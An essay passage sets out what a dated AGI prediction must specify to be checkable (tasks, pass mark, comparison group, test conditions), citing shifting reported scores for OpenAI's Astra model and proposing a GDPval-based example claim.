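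A dated claim about AGI can be checked only if it specifies, among other things, a set of tasks and a pass mark. The choice of tasks matters because a date for general AI that includes building a model car may be years later than one that doesn't. If there are several tests, the claim also needs a rule for combining their results. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the word "competently", which would let each reader choose a different pass mark and therefore a different date.

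The claim must also specify which people the system has to match. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation, and would presumably have given an earlier date for AI that beats the median professional.

Finally, it must state the test conditions. With an 85% pass mark on ARC-AGI-3, Astra passed only when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The conditions also include which run counts. According to Live Science, OpenAI's embargoed announcement gave Astra's score on that test as 98.6%, but the published page gave it as 99.9%. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of false answers from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that the company was repeating tests with slightly different settings to find the best result.

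One claim that meets all four requirements is that, by the end of 2027, a model on general sale will win or tie at least half of blind comparisons with professionals in each of GDPval's 44 occupations. Each professional will have at least ten years' experience, the tasks will be new and unpublished, and the model will get one attempt with the tools any customer can use. Many people would deny that such a model was an AGI, since it might still retain nothing from one day to the next, but they could all agree on whether the prediction had come true.
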